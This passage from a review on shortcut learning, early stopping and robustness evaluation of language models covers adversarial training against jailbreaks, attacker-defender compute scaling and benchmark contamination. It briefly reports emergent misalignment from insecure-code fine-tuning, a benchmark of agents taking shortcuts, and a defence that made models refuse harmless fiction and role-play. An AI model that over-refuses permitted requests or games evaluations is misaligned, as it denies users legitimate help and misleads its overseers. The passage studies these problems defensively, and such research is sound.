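Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, also found that stopping early can leave a shortcut in place. They fine-tuned BERT and similar models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a challenge set that targets a different shortcut, models' tendency to assume that one sentence implies another if they share most of their words. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply that the manager saw the tourists.

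Accuracy on ordinary validation data levelled off after about three epochs, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. BERT averaged 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work that fine-tuned it for fewer epochs. The gain was smaller on a second challenge set, made of sentence pairs with their words swapped, where the score rose from 33.5% to 36.1%.

The improvement came from a few training examples that contradict the shortcut. MultiNLI has about 393,000 examples, but only 727 have a second sentence whose words all appear in the first and that the first doesn't imply. When Tu and colleagues removed examples of this kind with high word overlap, most models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples made no difference. The loss on these rare examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

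A small calculation suggests why the model learns them late. Suppose that 1% of examples contradict a shortcut, and that a model relying on it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on the other 99% and 0.1 on these. The common examples contribute 0.99 × 0.105 = 0.104 to the average loss and the rare ones 0.01 × 2.30 = 0.023, or 18% of the total. Once the probability on the common examples reaches 0.99, they contribute only 0.010, and the rare examples account for 70% of the remaining loss, so fitting them becomes the main way to reduce it further.

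Group DRO puts that weight on the rare examples from the start, so the model can learn early what they have in common and may then only memorise their details if training continues. The two findings are therefore compatible. Stopping early can prevent this memorisation under a loss that emphasises the rare examples, but under an ordinary loss it can end training before the model has learned from them.

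In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found more evidence for the second half of this explanation. They fine-tuned BERT to recognise toxic comments in CivilComments, where the larger class has nearly eight times as many examples as the smaller one. To balance the classes, they either drew examples from the smaller class more often or gave them more weight in the loss. With both methods, worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training, on CelebA as well as CivilComments. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the few examples that are rare in both class and group, and report that well-tuned early stopping appears to reduce the damage. Larger pre-trained models generally helped the worst group, but only when the classes were balanced by a suitable method.

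Longer fine-tuning doesn't overcome every shortcut. Longer training on MultiNLI helped on HANS, but in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, BERT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI itself was almost the same after a short run as after a full one. Rare examples that contradict a shortcut differ in how hard they are to learn from, and there may be too few of them. To choose a stopping point, a developer needs validation examples that contradict the shortcut, and so has to know or suspect what it is.

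### Shortcuts in current language models

Newer work on shortcuts mostly changes the data or the updates instead of the stopping point. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares SFT with DPO and KTO, two methods that learn from human preferences, on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The training data contained a misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of examples. On one instruction-following task, DPO's accuracy was 40.1% at 10% and 37.1% at 90%. KTO scored 39.9% and SFT 32.9% at 90%. Models often, but not always, did worse when more examples contained the pattern, and no method was best on every task.

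*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a kind of shortcut learning. Its method, GRASP, removes from each update the part associated with an unwanted pattern. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on insecure code with GRASP gave no misaligned answers to general questions and kept 98% of its performance on the task. If that result holds more widely, a developer could let training finish without having to find a safe checkpoint.

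Training a model against shortcuts can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports tests on two models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, that handle both images and text. Fine-tuning them on more examples that break shortcuts raised their accuracy on shortcuts they had not seen in training, but lowered it on ordinary examples. The models may have been using some of those shortcuts to get the ordinary examples right.

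### Size and pre-training length don't reliably protect a model

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the largest controlled study of attacks on language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, on tasks such as detecting spam. For these classifiers, they measured attack success only on examples the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that ordinary mistakes didn't count.

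Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. In judging film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In detecting spam, they succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against a 124-million-parameter one. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. Size helped most clearly in Qwen2.5 chat models asked harmful questions, where larger models consistently resisted attacks better. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already had safety training, from which larger models seem to learn more efficiently.

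*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven finished open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and finds that size doesn't predict resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The ranking of the models also changed with the definition of a successful attack.

Evidence on longer pre-training is weaker because it comes from correlations between models that differ in many ways, which can't show how longer pre-training would affect any one model. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports that models trained on more tokens tended to resist simple attacks better, with correlations of about −0.5 between token count and attack success, but neither more tokens nor more parameters protected them against advanced attacks. Models trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) after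 pre-training usually resisted attacks better than counterparts also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

### Adversarial training works, but attackers can adapt

Adversarial training helped much more consistently than increasing model size in Howe and colleagues' experiments. In each round, they attacked the current classifier, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for every model size. Accuracy on clean validation data usually stayed level or improved.

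They report no rise in attack success late in training like the one in image classifiers, but their runs may have been too short to show one. Five rounds use 5,000 examples, a quarter of one pass over their original training set, whereas the CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained for 200 passes.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, but more computation, to reach a given level of robustness. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia results using a plan registered in advance. The computation needed to push attack success below 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much computation for adversarial training. Its pre-training takes about ten times as much, because all the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text,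 so adversarial training becomes a smaller share of the total computation. The result covers classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters, facing the kind of attack used in their training, and Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

Attackers can also use more computation. At every model size Howe and colleagues studied, an attacker could cancel a doubling of the defender's computation by less than doubling their own. For example, if the computation an attacker needed grew with the square root of the defender's, 1.4 times as much would be enough. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defence might eventually take less computation than attack, but only if the trend continued well beyond the models tested.

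Robustness to one attack carries over only partly to others. Training against a strong attack also protected the classifiers against a weaker one. Larger models kept most of their protection when the attack text moved slightly within the prompt, but models of every size failed when it moved further. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports that chat models gained some protection against longer attacks and unfamiliar kinds of attack. Some unfamiliar attacks still succeeded up to half the time against two of the models.

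Adversarial training can even teach a new shortcut. *CHASE* (2026) trains a model against attacks that another model discovers through reinforcement learning. The trained model resisted a broader range of attacks than one trained on fixed examples, but it also refused harmless requests involving fiction, role-play or games, which many attacks also use. Those refusals would look like an improvement if only attack success were measured.

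### Limiting the fit in language-model defences

*On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification* (2022) directly tested early stopping in adversarial training of a language model. It kept the model's weights fixed and trained a short sequence of vectors that the model processes before each text. On film reviews, stopping adversarial training after 20 epochs instead of 100 made the model slightly more robust to attacks that altered the review itself and slightly less robust to another kind of attack. Stopping early also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to below that of a model with no adversarial training. These results support early stopping much less strongly than the results on image classifiers do.

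Searching for word-based attacks takes a lot of computation, so many recent defences instead alter the vectors that represent words inside the model during training. Some also ignore an example once its loss falls below a threshold, which limits how closely the model fits this training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) keeps such a threshold to avoid training too far and preserve the model's usefulness, but *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the thresholds improved robustness. The two methods use different training prompts, so the right amount of fitting may depend on how varied those prompts are. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more weight to harder attacked examples, much as group DRO does to the worst group.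 The image and CivilComments results suggest that this weighting could make overfitting more likely, but that remains untested in this setting.

None of these studies measures a current chat model's resistance to new attacks at each checkpoint of a long adversarial training run, as Rice and colleagues did for image classifiers. The strong evidence that early stopping helps against attacks therefore comes from image classifiers. It may not apply to chat models, because image attacks make tiny changes to a fixed picture, while an attacker can rewrite a prompt completely. A developer can test for robust overfitting by saving checkpoints during adversarial training and testing each one on a kind of attack left out of training and on harmless requests that look similar.

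## Why do some robustness results fail to hold on a second test?

Robustness results often fail on a second test because researchers picked the checkpoint that scored best on the first, and part of that score was luck. Early stopping is especially prone to this problem because it always means choosing one checkpoint out of many. Other results fail because the first test measured something narrower than robustness, such as familiarity with a set of questions, or because the comparison relied on a single training run.

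### The luckiest of ten checkpoints

Suppose a training run has ten saved checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured score is the true accuracy plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a researcher who reports the best checkpoint will report about 71.5% on average, while the last checkpoint averages 70%. Early stopping therefore appears to improve accuracy by about 1.5 points, even though the stopping time made no difference. On a fresh test set, the noise is independent of which checkpoint was chosen, so the chosen checkpoint averages 70% and the gain disappears.

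The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints, from 1.2 points for five to 2.5 for a hundred, but it grows in direct proportion to the standard error of the scores. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.4 points on a test of 1,000 questions and 8.4 points on a test of 30. Real checkpoints are tested on the same questions, so their scores share some of the error. The shared part raises or lowers all the scores together and doesn't affect which checkpoint is chosen. If half of the variance is shared, the bias in the example falls from 1.5 points to 1.1.

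The checkpoint with the best score may really be better than average, but its score can still exaggerate the improvement. If the true accuracies of the ten checkpoints also vary with a standard deviation of one point, the top-scoring checkpoint looks 2.2 points better than average, and only 1.1 points of that will remain on a fresh test.

Researchers can avoid selection bias by choosing a model on one set of data and reporting its results on another. When Rice and colleagues did this with image classifiers, the best robust error changed by only 0.2 points, so selection bias can't explain the much larger robust overfitting they saw.

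Developers can make the same mistake across many versions of a model. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated queries of one held-out set among the ways test information can leak. This can happen even if no test question enters the training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) found a likely case among lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, many of which did substantially worse on new questions that closely resembled GSM8K, one of the leaderboard's tests. Their developers may have kept whichever versions scored highest on GSM8K, trained on leaked questions, or both.

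### When familiar data are a poor guide

Developers usually choose checkpoints by their accuracy on data similar to the training data. Even with a separate test set, this is a reliable way to choose a checkpoint that is robust to unfamiliar data only if accuracy on the two kinds of data rises and falls together.

Taori and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, studied this relationship in 204 image classifiers. Models with higher accuracy on the standard test generally had higher accuracy on shifted data too, so they fitted a baseline, β, that predicts the second from the first. A model's *effective robustness* is how far it beats that prediction:

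accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on the standard test).

They also defined *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a method causes. A method can raise effective robustness and still lower accuracy on shifted data. Suppose that β predicts 65% accuracy on shifted data for a model with 80% on the standard test, and 70% for a model with 84%. A fully trained model scores 84% on the standard test and 70% on shifted data, while an early-stopped checkpoint scores 80% and 67%. Stopping early has raised effective robustness from 0 to 2 points, but its relative robustness is −3 points because the early-stopped model makes more mistakes on the shifted data. Someone who compared only effective robustness, or only the drop in accuracy between the two tests, would choose the worse model. Few of the models that Taori and colleagues tested had both kinds of robustness, and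 none had high levels of both.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on several image datasets, including satellite and wildlife photographs. The correlations held across model designs, training settings and lengths of training. This supports using ordinary validation accuracy to choose a checkpoint. But the relationship was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a dataset of tissue images. A strong correlation among models whose accuracy varies widely is also little help in choosing among ten checkpoints within a percentage point or two of each other.

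Language models provide clearer exceptions. In Jin and colleagues' card game (2025), accuracy under the changed rule fell while accuracy under the familiar rule kept rising, so using accuracy on familiar data to decide when to stop would have meant training for too long. On Tu and colleagues' challenge set, the same method might have ended training too early.

### New questions for an old benchmark

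The questions in public benchmarks may also have been in the training data, a problem called contamination. This can distort a comparison between short and long training. A model that trains for longer may train on a leaked question more times, so its score can rise without any improvement on new questions.

Zhang and colleagues measured the problem by writing a replacement for GSM8K. Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. Of these, 1,375 passed checks of their answers and general quality. Matching the sizes of the answers to GSM8K's left 1,205, which became GSM1k. When 19 other annotators tried to pick the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Annotators working for 15 minutes solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones (4.4 against 4.1), so the new test doesn't seem to be harder.

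The worst models scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on the original test. The Phi and Mistral families scored lower in almost every version and size, but the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave the original test questions a higher probability tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had memorised part of the test. The correlation was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation is probably not the whole explanation.

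Small gaps between test scores may be due to chance. For a model with 80% accuracy, the difference between its scores on a test of 1,205 questions and on GSM8K's 1,319 has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gap of less than 3 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

A model with a large gap between its scores on the old and new tests can still be good at new problems. Phi-2's score dropped by 6% on GSM1k, but it still solved over half of the problems, about as many as Llama2-70B, which is more than 25 times its size. The gap shows only that the public score is too high, though Zhang and colleagues call it overfitting. If an early-stopped checkpoint scores 70% on the old test and 69% on the new one, and the full run scores 78% and 72%, the full run is still the better model despite its larger drop.

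### Rewriting the same questions

Writing new problems by hand is slow. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They also made a version called NoOp, which adds a remark that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem about counting kiwis, the added remark is that five of them are smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. The table gives the accuracy of six of the 25 models they tested.

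| Model | Original 100 questions | Rewritten questions | NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The main objection is that, when they tested whether scores on the 50 rewritten sets differed from the original score (first column), they treated the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. For Phi-3.5-mini, the original score's standard error is about 3.2 points, so the drop of 5.9 points is less than two standard errors.

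*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) allowed for this uncertainty and found that three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the rewritten questions, while one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful because of what looks like a copying error. Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version have the same published score and standard deviation on the rewritten questions, as do the two Llama3-8B models. Taking all the models together, the paper found weak evidence of a decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that the differences aren't significant under these assumptions, but disputed the assumptions.

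The rewritten questions also tended to have larger numbers, which made them harder. In a template that Ivanova and colleagues examined, the original question had 62 toys and the new versions had between 100 and 500. They estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all the arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%, even if it set up every calculation correctly. This decrease is close to the model's overall drop, but the estimate comes from a single template.

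Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models, comparing each question with its own variants, which is a more sensitive test. Eight models' scores changed significantly, before any correction for testing 20 models. After accounting for the size of the numbers in the questions, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. That doesn't prove there is no effect in those four, but a general claim about all language models needs stronger evidence.

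The NoOp drop is much larger, and Ivanova and colleagues found it significant for every model. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong forum post, tests for this drop in GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because the original NoOp questions were never released, the post uses 945 new ones written by Opus 4.6. On the full set, accuracy fell much as it had in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which of the added remarks were truly irrelevant and kept only the 117 questions with such remarks. On these, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

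GPT-4o also recovered, so ambiguous questions may have caused much of the original drop, and improvements in models since 2024 may explain little of the recovery. But the filter may have kept the remarks that language models most easily ignore. When a second model judged the questions, it kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. The stricter set has so few questions that a real drop of a few points could go undetected.

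### Practice with the format of a test

Training on tasks similar to a benchmark can raise a model's score even if the model has never seen the benchmark's questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. For the same pre-training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned every model for three epochs on the same task data (about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K), the newer models' advantage nearly vanished.

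Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to have come from practice with multiple-choice questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no clear advantage under the usual scoring, which doesn't present the options as a list. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, the newer models did show an advantage, which memorising the questions would not explain.

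*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) finds a similar effect in fine-tuned reasoning models, which beat their base models by 27% on average in direct tests. The gap almost disappeared after reinforcement learning at test time made the models familiar with the task, although some models trained on the answers of strong teacher models kept an advantage.

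Answer format can therefore distort the results of a study of how long to fine-tune. A checkpoint may lose points on a general test because it no longer answers in the expected format, or gain them because it has learned to. Giving every checkpoint the same brief practice with the format would make the comparison fairer, but might also restore abilities that the model had forgotten, so it is safest to report scores with and without the practice.

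### One training run is a sample of one

Training the same model twice gives different results, because a random seed sets the starting values of new weights and the order of the data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning project that repeated one recipe, changing only the seed. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the usual margin of error was 3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. The project had been reporting differences between recipes that were smaller than this variation.

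The amount of variation depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that, among standard language tasks, accuracy varied most on RTE, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2) over five fine-tuning seeds. Scoring can also add noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that scores on small mathematics tests varied by 5 to 15 points between repeated evaluations of the same model. On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME competition, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Sampling several answers to each question reduces this noise, but not the variation between training runs.

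Pre-training loss is much more stable. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model five times, and its validation loss had a standard deviation of 0.008. Their improvement from strong weight decay was more than 20 times as large, so seed variation can't explain it. Changing only the starting weights or only the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both, so fixing one of them would barely make a comparison more precise.

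Averages over many benchmarks can be stable too. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports three runs of the last 10% of a 1.6-billion-parameter model's training, each on different data. The average over ten tasks varied by only 0.1 points, although scores on one task ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. The three runs shared the first 90% of training, so fully separate runs might differ more.

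Researchers run experiments only once mainly because training is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies training on artificial symbol sequences before ordinary text. Its experiments on 3-billion-parameter models used about 1.07 trillion tokens in total, and it tested only one configuration with three seeds. The model's ability to retrieve exact wording improved with two seeds and got slightly worse with the third. The study's conclusion about retrieval therefore rests on gains across several tasks and data mixtures. Such agreement can partly replace repeated seeds, as it did in Yano and colleagues' comparisons of models trained with and without learning-rate decay.

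*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating noise with less compute, using the variation in score among the last few checkpoints of one run. Researchers can use this estimate to tell when a difference is too small to trust, but not whether another run would reach its best score at the same point in training, because neighbouring checkpoints share the same history.

The evidence on catastrophic overtraining in OLMo-1B has this limit, because repeated fine-tuning can't make up for having only one pre-training run. Suppose that the drop between two checkpoints varies with a standard deviation of 1 point between pre-training runs and 1.5 points between fine-tuning runs. With one pre-training run and n fine-tuning runs, the standard error is

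√(1² + 1.5²/n),

which is 1.3 points for n = 3 and never falls below 1, however many times the researchers repeat the fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein's work on misalignment shows how much a second run can matter, since three of their models counted as misaligned on only one seed.

### How to design a sound test

To test whether two epochs of fine-tuning make a model more robust than eight, a developer needs to give each length its own complete learning-rate schedule, with the same peak and final rates. The developer should also try the same number of settings for each length, because more attempts make a high score by chance more likely.

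Developers should use separate data for training, choosing checkpoints and the final test. If the aim is robustness to unfamiliar inputs, the selection set needs some unfamiliar examples, and the final test should include a kind of shift that the selection set doesn't. Otherwise the result covers only shifts the developers knew about in advance. They should use the final test once, after making all their choices.

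Variants of one question belong in the same set, because a model that has seen one version has an advantage on the others. They also provide less information than independent questions would. If 100 templates have 50 variants each, and results on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 questions provide only as much information as 5,000/(1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 200, independent ones. The uncertainty calculation should therefore treat the template as the unit.

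The developer should repeat the whole procedure with several seeds, including the choice of checkpoint. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the developer needs about 16 runs at each training length to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Three runs at each length could reliably detect only a difference of about 5 points or more. Developers can rarely afford to repeat a large pre-training run, but they can repeat the procedure at a small scale and use the single large run to check whether the result carries over.

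Finally, the test should cover more than one kind of shift. According to *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), robustness to artificial alterations doesn't necessarily bring robustness to natural changes. For a language model, the test could reasonably include new questions of a familiar kind, text from an unfamiliar source and prompts written by an attacker. If the developer plans to quantise the model or fine-tune it further, the test should also include those changes to the weights. The results for each shift should appear separately, with the scores alongside the drops, because an average could hide the fact that a method helps with unfamiliar text but makes the model easier to attack.
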